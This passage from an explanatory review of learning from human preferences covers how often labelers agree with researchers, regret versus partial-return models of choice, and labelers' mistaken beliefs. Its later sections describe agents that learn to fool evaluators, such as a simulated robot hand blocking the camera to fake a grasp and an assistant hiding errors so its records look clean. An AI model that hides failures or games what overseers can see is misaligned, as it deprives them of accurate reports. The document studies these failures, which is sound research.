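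The advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset for statements that the original didn't support. The copying model was accurate in 26 of 30 cases on Reddit and 29 of 30 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. This second model paraphrased badly, often swapping names or running separate sentences together. After further training on human labels, it still copied much less than the first model, but it was accurate in only 11 and 20 cases.

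Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that labelers followed their instructions, which told them to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The original model was accurate when it copied, so the labels rewarded copying. But this doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. For that, the team suspects that labelers saved time by mostly checking whether a summary was copied. Labels arrived while the model trained, which made quality control difficult, and the team didn't catch the habit.

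The quality control may even have helped spread a misunderstanding. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labelers. It then tested freelancers on questions where those labelers agreed, and dropped the freelancers who did badly. This removes careless people, but it also removes anyone who reads the task differently from the trusted labelers, even if they read it as the researchers do. Scale sometimes also checked answers against the researchers' own, so the problem may have been small.

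Labelers followed the instructions when these were clear. Those judging how happy a continuation was were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. One night a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce what labelers had rated lowest. By morning it wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

### Teaching labelers the researchers' standard

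Six of the eight researchers tried again the next year with a different approach to labeling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) define their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves and discussing disagreements with a few labelers before writing instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through paid training in which, for some pairs, they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries of it, labelers had to write down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed summaries that only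 make sense to someone who has read the post. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours and sometimes on video calls. The researchers gave regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers.

Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77 percent of pairs (plus or minus two points), while researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent (plus or minus four). This suggests that labelers matched a researcher about as well as another researcher would. Both figures come from pairs of summaries written by one small model. Over the whole training set, the team estimates that labelers agreed with researchers 73 percent of the time, ranging from about 65 percent for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to 85 percent for the best labelers on the easiest.

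The chat room and the feedback may not explain the whole improvement, because much else changed. Labelers chose between two summaries instead of four, and the team collected labels in large batches between training runs. Dismissing labelers who disagree also raises agreement, even if nobody learns anything. Only experiments that vary the instructions alone can isolate their effect.

### Were the labelers wrong about the news?

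The trained labelers of 2020 still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary. They gave the copied openings an average of 6.23 on a seven-point scale and the references 5.54, partly because the openings were one and a half times as long. After the team adjusted for length, the openings scored 5.68, still slightly ahead.

Stiennon and colleagues reviewed a sample of 143 judgments to check that labelers weren't mistaken in preferring an article's copied opening to its reference summary. In 20 of them, the labeler had scored the opening at least three points higher than the reference, and in 7 the reference had led by at least that much. Of the 20 lower-scored references, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that the article didn't. The references were bullet-point highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who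 had already seen the headline. A labeler who sees only the article has to assume that the extra facts are made up. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably and that the highlights made poor references.

So for news, much of what the team had called a mismatch in 2019 probably came from the references. The 2019 instructions for news listed information that wasn't in the article as a fault, so labelers who rejected references containing such information were following the instructions. This conclusion rests on 20 cases, picked because the labelers' preference was so strong, and the researchers read the labelers' explanations while judging the cases, which may have swayed them. But the researchers had expected the opposite result, which makes the check more convincing.

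The references explain less of the mismatch on Reddit. The 2019 labelers preferred the first three sentences of a post to its reference summary 97 percent of the time, whereas simple copying did poorly with the trained labelers of 2020. The references may also explain some of this difference, because the 2020 team filtered out the shortest ones and found that very short ones were usually bad. But bad references can't have caused the 38 percent agreement in 2019, because the researchers measured it only on outputs of the original model.

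### Two chatbots, two ways of hiring

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used agreement with researchers as a hiring test. Applicants ranked several answers to each prompt and flagged sensitive texts, and the team compared both the rankings and the flags with its own. The cutoff for each was about 75 percent agreement, though the team applied it loosely. Such a score tends to overstate how well the people hired will agree later, because some pass by luck. For example, an applicant who really agrees with the researchers 70 percent of the time has about a one in five chance of scoring above 75 percent on a 50-question test.

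A second group of labelers, hired without screening, agreed with one another on 77.3 percent of comparisons, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened group. Selecting people who agreed with the researchers evidently didn't make them agree more with one another. The labelers' own impressions couldn't have revealed a problem either. All 19 who answered a survey said the instructions made their task clear, though the screened group disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

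Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic took the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They largely let workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, hoping that the variety of the data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. They chose workers for their writing ability, guessing that people who held interesting conversations with the model would also judge it well. When they later compared the workers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers, agreement averaged about 63 percent, which they call poor.

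Because these projects gave labelers different numbers of options, kappa is a fairer comparison than the raw percentages:

| Project | Options | Labeler-researcher agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, one small model | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, all training data | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
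| Bai and colleagues | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

After the correction, Anthropic's 63 percent is about as good as the 44 percent on happy continuations. Agreement in the 2020 project is well above both, and about as high as the 2019 researchers' agreement with each other (0.48 and 0.49).

Despite low agreement on single pairs, Anthropic's reward model did much better than language models not trained on the comparisons on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness written by researchers. Random disagreements mostly cancel out over some 160,000 comparisons, but habits that workers share don't. For instance, workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, despite the instruction that "lying isn't helpful". The team hadn't expected them to check facts.

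It is also unclear who was right in the other 37 percent of cases. Anthropic's workers wrote the questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted to find out, while a researcher checking their choices was presumably reading someone else's conversation. The worker may therefore have been the better judge of whether an answer was helpful.

Another source of disagreement is asking for several qualities in a single choice. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), workers agreed with one another on 69 percent of pairs when they judged only helpfulness and 67 percent when they judged only safety, but on 62 percent when they gave one overall preference. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the labels approved at least 90 percent of the separate judgments and less than 80 percent of the combined ones. (Approving a label is easier than choosing the same answer independently, so these rates don't belong in the table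 above.)

### When the principles run out

An overall preference requires labelers to weigh one principle against another, often without being told how. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares them to judges, who also have discretion where the law doesn't settle a case. Suppose the principles are to be helpful, to avoid harm and to refer people to experts. In an emergency, "911" is a better answer than "You should call the emergency telephone number", and no principle favors the longer answer. But "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful than "See a doctor", which refers the person to an expert. The principles conflict, so the labeler has to decide which matters more. Labelers also have discretion when no principle favors either answer.

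Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to decide which answer each principle favored. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs of answers. Where at least one principle favored an answer and none conflicted, human labelers chose the other answer in 28.9 percent of Anthropic's pairs and 14.4 percent of the PKU pairs, and the researchers call these labels arbitrary.

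That word is too strong for what the researchers measured. The labelers had never seen these 21 principles. A single principle is enough for a "consensus" if the other twenty favor neither answer, and a labeler might reasonably overrule it because the other answer was better written. The consensus also reflects GPT-4o's interpretation. When the researchers simply asked models which answer was better, GPT-4o went against the consensus in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's pairs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9 percent and DeepSeek-V3 in 16 percent. If other capable models differ from GPT-4o this often, some of the 28.9 percent of cases where labelers went against the consensus are probably differences of interpretation too.

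The same data suggest that labelers picked up the developers' broad priorities. When principles conflicted in Anthropic's harmlessness data, labelers most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. They seldom favored helpfulness, obedience or protecting free speech. These choices suit a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle prevailed in every conflict, so labelers were weighing cases rather than applying a fixed ranking.

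Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a longer list of principles would not remove this discretion. A general principle doesn't determine which features of a case matter or how much weight it should get against another principle. Somebody has to decide, in the instructions, in a tie-breaking rule or while labeling, and the finished labels don't show who did. If so, labelers can't recover an intended ordering for some pairs, because the developers haven't formed one yet. However, developers may hold a consistent view that they have never written down. In the 2020 summarization project, researchers agreed on about 95 percent of the comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion can lead people to give in as well as persuade them, but this level of agreement suggests that a team can often settle on an ordering when it tries.

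### The public and the Model Spec

OpenAI has published its objective in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people could reasonably differ. They ranked by their own preferences and didn't have to read the Spec. On average, they agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

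This is a rough indication of how much of a developer's objective people would reproduce with no task description. It is probably an overestimate, because the rankings based on the Spec came from a model, GPT-5 Thinking. Earlier training on human preferences may have drawn the model's reading of the Spec toward what people like anyway, as OpenAI acknowledges. Staff who knew the intended meaning helped review the proposed changes, but they couldn't have supplied the hundreds of thousands of rankings needed. Most of the answers were also written to represent different opinions, which should make them easier to choose between than two similar summaries.

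*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria for a good answer to each prompt. Some were drafted in advance and others were written by participants, who also rated how much each one mattered. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model avoid religious commentary, and another is that it include the relevant Islamic context. In a follow-up study, the team scored new answers by these criteria and asked people to rank the answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time, whether they came from the original study or were new.

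Even a standard that people hold and helped write predicts their individual choices only modestly. Some of the shortfall comes from pooling the views of many participants, and some from the test, in which two of the three answers were rewrites of the third. The same scores matched the crowd's average ranking about 75 percent of the time. Agreement rates can differ by some 15 points depending on whether scores are compared with individuals or with their average, which matters when interpreting a figure like OpenAI's 80 percent.

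### Does the developers' judgment deserve to be the yardstick?

When labelers stand in for the developers, as in the 2020 project, the developers' judgment is the right yardstick by definition. A labeler with better taste than the developers has still not reproduced their ordering. But a researcher's quick choice is only a noisy sign of what that researcher would conclude after careful thought. Suppose researchers share one considered ordering and each matches it with probability $p$, while a labeler matches it with probability $q$. If their slips are independent, then on a choice between two items:

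$$P(\text{labeler and researcher agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The second term covers pairs on which both are wrong. For two researchers, the formula becomes $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Their 73 percent agreement in 2020 implies that $p$ is about 0.84, and the labelers' 77 percent agreement with them implies that $q$ is about 0.90. So a labeler who disagrees with a researcher on nearly a quarter of pairs could be wrong on only about a tenth of all pairs. These numbers are rough because of the margins of error, and the independence assumption fails if people tend to make the same mistakes. Still, disagreement with one researcher is weak evidence that a labeler is wrong. Even a whole team can change its mind after looking closely, as happened with the news summaries.

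For contested questions, considered judgment may not be enough either. Stiennon and colleagues write that deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward, but that researchers' labels are probably not the right gold standard where people disagree about how a model should behave. They suggest including people from the groups the technology affects, both to define good behavior and to label it. Ouyang and colleagues likewise don't claim that researchers, hired labelers or customers are the right source of preferences. In its public survey, OpenAI treated some disagreements as reasons to change the Model Spec and set others aside on grounds of principle or practicality. It kept the final say but didn't assume that a person who disagreed with the document was mistaken.

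Hiring tests can hide such disagreements. Ouyang and colleagues wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but one of their tests measured whether applicants agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive. An applicant who noticed an offense the researchers had missed would have scored lower for it.

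## Do people rank what happened or how well the agent chose?

Many of the disagreements over text came down to what the developers wanted, but people can also rank clips differently from the reward total when they know the objective exactly. Suppose a delivery van starts five moves from its destination. It loses 1 for every move, earns 1 for each coin it picks up, and earns 50 for reaching the destination, which ends the trip. In clip A, the van drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. In clip B, it drives three moves toward the destination and picks up none. Clip A has the higher total, −1 against −3. A viewer who knows all these numbers may still choose B, because that van is now two moves from the destination and the other is eight moves away. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar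 example.

### Two ways to score a clip

Partial return is $\sum_t r_t$, the sum of the rewards in the clip. Regret compares the clip with the best the agent could have done. It needs one more quantity, the value $V^*(s)$ of a situation $s$, which is the total reward an agent would collect from there on if it always chose the best action. When every action has a predictable result,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

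The start value is the total the agent could have earned. The term in brackets is what it earned plus what it can still earn.

| | Partial return | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4 |
| Clip B | −3 | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

(The figures assume that each coin pays only once, so the van in clip A can't collect the same coins on its way back.)

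To predict choices from regret, the Bradley-Terry formula uses negative regret in place of the partial return. Under this formula, a labeler who goes by partial return picks A 88 percent of the time, and one who goes by regret picks B 98 percent of the time. Both understand the same objective, but they usually give opposite labels.

The two rules give the same ranking when both clips start in the same situation and run until the task is over, because then no reward is left to earn. They can give different rankings for short clips from the middle of a longer task, which is what labelers of games and robots usually see.

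If luck plays a part, regret needs a more general formula:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

Here $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and chooses perfectly afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return but still has positive regret, because the ticket loses money on average.

### What people chose in a delivery game

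Knox and colleagues tested the two rules in 2022. They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The game showed rewards in dollars. A move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, reaching the destination paid $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the trip. Participants learned that the goal was to make as much money as possible and drove the delivery van on several practice maps. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

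The team kept data from only 50 people, after dropping 58 who did poorly on a quiz about the game and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. Hitting a sheep is bad under both rules, so dropping those 35 doesn't obviously favor either rule. But the results come only from attentive people who understood the task.

The 50 people made 1,812 choices. The table shows how well each rule predicted those choices, measured by the loss from the first section, averaged over pairs. The right-hand column converts that loss into the probability the rule typically gave to the answer people chose.

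| Rule | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start value, partial return and end value, weighted to fit | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret fits people's choices better than partial return, improving on a coin flip by about 1.6 times as much. Neither rule predicts individual choices well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because "same" counts as half a vote for each clip, so no rule can get a loss below 0.693 on those pairs.

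Partial return uses weights of 0 on the start value, 1 on the partial return and 0 on the end value. Regret uses −1, 1 and 1. The weights that best fit people's judgments were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People gave what the van could still earn almost as much weight as what it had already earned, but they gave where it had started only about half the weight that regret does.

On their original scale, these weights predict that people would choose clip B in the coin example about 78 percent of the time. They also predict a bias that neither rule has. If two vans each make three perfect moves, one starting five moves from the destination and the other ten, both have a partial return of −3 and a regret of 0. The weights predict that people would still pick the van that started closer about two times in three.

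The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the rules disagree, so the experiment can't show how often the rules would disagree in an ordinary dataset. The game also had no luck in it, so judging how well the van chose gives the same ranking as judging how well off it ended up compared with where it began. The results are good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, but they don't show whether people would credit a good decision that turned out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded.

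Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found the same leaning toward regret in people with no special training. They also trained people to choose by either regret or partial return. In one experiment, regret fit untrained people's choices better than partial return fit the choices of people trained to use it, though each group had only ten people.

Regret, the better-fitting rule, also needed fewer labels. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from sets of roughly 20 to 90 human choices, regret led to near-perfect driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more choices, both rules always led to near-perfect driving, but partial return did so only because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than random moves.

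### When perfect labels leave the best policy open

The second batch was necessary because partial return can leave out information that designers need, even if labelers make no mistakes. Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing gives −10. If winning gives 11, the risk returns 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If winning gives 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should play safe.

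| | Winning pays 11 | Winning pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Take the risk | Play safe |
| Error-free ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Error-free ranking by regret | Win and loss tied, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tied |

Labelers who judge by partial return give the same labels in both cases, so the designers cannot learn from them which action is best, however many labels they collect. If labelers judge by regret instead, they rank the decision to take the risk, and their labels change when the best decision changes.

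Labelers' mistakes could in principle supply the missing information, since labelers err less often when the difference is larger. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeler prefers the safe clip to the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the reward for winning is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. Designers would need tens of thousands of labels on a single pair to tell these rewards apart.

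If all clips are equally long, choices based on partial return also can't reveal the reward for each move. Suppose every move in the coin example added 1 to the return instead of subtracting 1. Clip A's partial return would rise from −1 to 5 and clip B's from −3 to 3. The difference would still be 2, so labelers would choose exactly as before, but the best policy would now be to drive around forever. This doesn't contradict the first section's theorem that choices reveal everything except an unimportant constant, because that theorem concerns complete courses of events, where the constant counts only once. Here it counts once per move, and trips differ in length.

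To address this, the second batch of pairs included clips in which the trip ended early, which carry information about the cost of a move. Designers can also make every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

Knox and colleagues prove that error-free regret labels on every possible pair of clips always identify the best policies. A clip with only best moves has a regret of 0 and every other clip has more, so the top-ranked clips show the best move in each situation. The proof requires labelers to recognize those moves, which is difficult. The researchers designed the delivery game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would usually struggle to find the best route.

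Regret has a modest advantage over partial return when data is limited. In simulations on 100 random grids, each rule was trained on scripted labels that followed that rule. With 30 labels, regret led to near-perfect behavior on 83 grids and partial return on 73. With 3,000 labels, regret did so on 96 and partial return on 91.

### Why the wrong rule often works anyway

Most algorithms assume that people choose by partial return, so if people lean toward regret, it is surprising that the algorithms do as well as they do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The algorithm fits a score to each move so that the totals explain people's choices. When people choose by regret, the fitted score is the negative of the move's regret, so the best move scores 0 and any other move scores below 0.

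In the coin example, a move toward the destination would score 0. A move away would score −2, because it uses one move and undoing it takes another, or −1 if it picks up a coin. A van that maximizes these scores still drives straight to the destination, even though they aren't the true rewards. It also learns faster, because it doesn't have to reach the destination to find out a move was good. Something similar may have happened in Enduro, where contractors' labels rewarded progress toward overtaking.

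The danger again comes from the constant that the labels don't determine. If all the learned scores are 1.5 too high, a move toward the destination scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5, so a van can gain 1 on every round trip by shuttling back and forth without ever arriving. If the scores are too low, every move loses points and the agent hurries to end the task. That is harmless in a delivery but would be harmful in a task that is supposed to continue.

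The researchers tested this in simulations on 90 small grids, comparing agents that treated the scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring move each time. Treating the scores as rewards was often harmless, since the two kinds of agent did equally well in all but 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, whether going in circles gained or lost points predicted which agent did better. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with nothing more to gain or lose, reduced the problem but didn't remove it, so designers can't count on the mistake being harmless.

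### When the labeler is wrong about the future

A labeler who judges by regret has to estimate what will happen after the clip, and that estimate can be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The labeler wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. An algorithm that assumes the labeler knows how the grid works would infer that the labeler wants the robot at the left edge.

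They propose to score a clip by its partial return plus the labeler's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The algorithm learns the rewards and the estimates separately, so it can distinguish the labeler's desire for the treasure from their mistaken beliefs about the grid. They prove that the learned rewards match the labeler's goals if some reward function describes those goals and the labeler ranks clips by the futures they imagine following them. The method also works for labelers who rank clips by partial return alone, since their estimates can be zero everywhere.

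They tested the method only in simulations, but the delivery data are relevant to it. Their rule gives the start value a weight of 0, while regret gives it a weight of −1. The weight fitted to people's choices was −0.53, about halfway between the two.

A labeler can also be wrong about the agent. Regret is calculated as if the agent will choose perfectly after the clip ends, but a labeler may expect it to make mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. If a labeler wrongly expects perfect driving and prefers the cliff road, training will teach an imperfect car to take it.

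In their model, the score of a clip is

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t \, \text{Adv}^{b}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\text{Adv}^{b}$ is the advantage of an action, or how much more reward it leads to than the labeler would otherwise expect from this agent in that situation. The $b$ means that the labeler works this out from the policy they believe the agent follows, which may not be its real one. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The scores then go into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual. If the labeler believes the agent is perfect, the model becomes the regret rule with discounting.

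The ideal belief is the one whose labels lead to the best trained agent. It is usually neither perfection nor the agent's current skill, since the labels should suit the agent that will exist after training. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief:

$$J_{\text{trained}} \geq J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

$J_{\text{best}}$ is the expected total reward of an agent trained on labels from the ideal belief, $J_{\text{trained}}$ is the expected total reward of the agent actually trained, and $\delta$ is how far the labeler misjudges the value of one action. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ covers the worst case, in which the agent repeats the mistake at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a misjudgment of 1 could lower the expected total reward by up to 100.

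The proof assumes single-action clips, error-free choices and an agent that follows every label. The paper extends the bound to several misjudgments by using the largest one. This seems too optimistic. A labeler who overrates a bad action by 1 and underrates a good one by 1 can misjudge the difference by 2, so doubling $\delta$ would be safer.

The team also simulated the cliff problem on a 7-by-7 grid. Some agents had a fixed chance of making a random move at each step. The scripted labelers assumed a value for this chance, which was not always correct. The table gives the average reward of the trained agents.

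| Chance assumed by labeler | Agent's real chance: 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns, as the theory predicts. But wrongly assuming a perfect agent worsened the result by only 0.37 points when the chance of a random move was 30 percent, and by 1.09 when it was 50 percent. Underestimating a perfect agent worsened it by between 4 and 6 points. On this grid, at least, labelers do more harm by underestimating the agent than by overestimating it.

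To test whether such beliefs affect real people, the team showed participants videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one car was faster and left less room for error. For example, one car overtook a slow vehicle while the other waited behind it.

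Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 per group. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 65 percent of the time. The control group didn't differ significantly from either.

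The videos changed people's choices in the experiment, but it is less clear that they did so by changing beliefs about the car. People wrote more negatively about its driving after the crash video, but seeing a crash may also make people care more about safety in general, which would be a change in what they want. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on less confident answers could be different.

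### What counts as an error in a scripted comparison

A scripted labeler that adds up the rewards in each clip will always choose clip A in the coin example. A person who chooses B then counts as wrong, even though B is the better driving under the same rewards. If the two rules disagreed on a fifth of the pairs in a dataset, a person who judged perfectly by regret would match only 80 percent of the labels. Like the treatment of ties, this may make the match rates in Metcalf and colleagues' study understate how well people judged the walker. Nobody has measured how often the rules disagree on those clips, so the size of the effect is unknown.

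Researchers could instead script labelers that follow regret. This is easy on a small grid, where a computer can work out the best move from every square, but very hard for a robot or a medical simulator. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, avoid the problem by having their scripted labeler compare whole runs instead of short clips, since ranking by what happened and ranking by how well the agent chose then largely agree. But each label then carries less information about which action was good. One of their tasks is to control a diabetic patient's insulin over 5,760 steps, and a single comparison of two such runs doesn't show which doses made the difference.

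### How far the difference reaches

The direct evidence that people lean toward regret comes from people who had learned the exact rewards and were judging three-move clips on small grids. In a more complex task, people may find it much harder to see which move is best, and their choices could then follow regret less closely. Bradley Knox is an author of all three human studies described here, so an independent replication would be valuable.

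The two rules hardly differ when people compare single answers to the same prompt. The answers start from the same situation, and if the conversation ends there, both rules rank them only by each answer's reward. Knox and colleagues (2023) show that the usual way of training language models is the same under either rule, because it scores each answer and favors the one with the highest score.

The difference matters again in longer conversations. Suppose a user asks for help with a broken printer and the assistant asks which operating system they have. That reply hasn't solved anything, so a labeler who goes by partial return would mark it down. One who goes by regret would prefer it to a wrong guess, because it leads to a better answer later. The usual training method picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn and ignores later turns. That is strange if the scores are rewards, but it makes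 sense if labelers have already taken the rest of the conversation into account. None of these studies tested whether labelers do this.

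## What happens when labelers cannot see what the objective depends on?

In the delivery game, people could see the whole map and knew every reward. Labelers of more complicated behavior often can't see everything that matters. The best-known case is in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work by Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to block the camera's view of it instead, which looked like a grasp on video. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped labelers judge depth.

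The labelers knew that they wanted a grasp, so they were missing information rather than misreading the objective. Researchers can tell these two problems apart by showing the same people more, without changing the instructions, and checking whether their labels change. Christiano and colleagues could remove invisible torques from their robot rewards, but the reward for a grasping task has to depend on the grasp, even when labelers cannot see it.

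OpenAI doesn't report how many labels were wrong, so the case shows only that this failure can happen. But if one camera angle makes a miss look like a grasp, an agent trained on the labels may well learn to exploit that angle.

### What the labeler thinks happened

In the model by Lang and colleagues from the first section, labelers go by the reward they expect. A labeler sees an observation $o$, such as a log or a video, instead of the full course of events $s$. The labeler's belief $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability they give to each course of events that might lie behind the observation, and the observation's score is its expected reward:

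$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here $G(s)$ is the true total reward. With unlimited comparisons, a standard reward model learns these scores, which measure how good behavior looks. Training then produces the policy that looks best.

For example, suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that a labeler believes 80 percent of clean-looking records mean success.

| What happened | Record | True reward | Labeler's score |
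|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Clean | 1 | 0.8 |
| Failure that leaves no trace | Clean | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Openly reported failure | Shows the failure | 0 | 0 |

The labeler can't tell a hidden failure from a success. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the labeler prefers a hidden failure to a reported one in 69 percent of comparisons, although both are worth nothing. An agent that succeeds at 60 percent of its tasks and reports the rest as failures gets an average score of 0.48. If it hides every failure instead, it gets 0.8, the same score as an agent that hides every failure and succeeds at only 10 percent of its tasks. Training on these labels favors hiding failures, and once all failures are hidden, it does nothing to make them rarer.

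The belief may be accurate when labeling starts, but it becomes wrong as the agent changes. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between average score and average reward disappears if labelers know exactly which policy they are judging and reason perfectly about it. Such a labeler would score clean records from the last agent at only 0.1. The researchers call this case unrealistic. Telling labelers how often clean records have turned out to be failures might still stop a collapsing agent from keeping its high score, but it wouldn't help them tell one clean record from another.

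### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues predict two kinds of failure, both defined by comparison with the truly best policy. In one, called deceptive inflation, labelers overestimate the agent more than they would the best policy, for example because its failures are hidden, so its score is higher. The term doesn't imply intent, since an agent can learn to leave clean records just because they earn higher scores.

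In overjustification, labelers underestimate the agent less, but it earns less true reward. The labeler in the example scores a clean success at 0.8, although its true reward is 1. Suppose the agent can add proof of its success, perhaps as a long report that somebody has to read, and that this lowers the true reward by 0.1. The labeler scores a proven success at 0.9, its true reward, so training favors adding the proof. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting with an advisor going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

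Their main result is that if the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't among the best-looking ones, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is short. For any policy,

$$\text{average score} = \text{average true reward} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

The best-looking policy has a higher score than the truly best one but a lower true reward, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Deceptive inflation is more overestimation with a higher score, and overjustification is less underestimation with a lower true reward.

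The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that labelers choose as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, and that the learning algorithm treats labelers as if they had seen everything. It also assumes that the agent can't directly influence what labelers observe, which is optimistic because many agents write the reports people use to judge them. The theorem doesn't quantify the lost reward, which could be very small.

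Making labelers more suspicious can replace one failure with the other. If the labeler trusts only 50 percent of clean records, a hidden failure scores 0.5 instead of 0.8. But the agent then gains from proving its success whenever the penalty for doing so is below 0.5, up from 0.2 before. Lang and colleagues found the same trade-off when simulated labelers judged the software assistant from the first section. Overly trusting labelers taught it to hide errors, and in a second task overly suspicious ones taught it to produce long logs they didn't want to read.

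### When the objective can still be recovered

Designers who know what labelers believe can sometimes work backward from the labels to the true rewards. In the example, let $x$ be the value of a success and $y$ the value of a hidden failure, with a reported failure fixed at 0. The labels reveal only that

$$0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8$$

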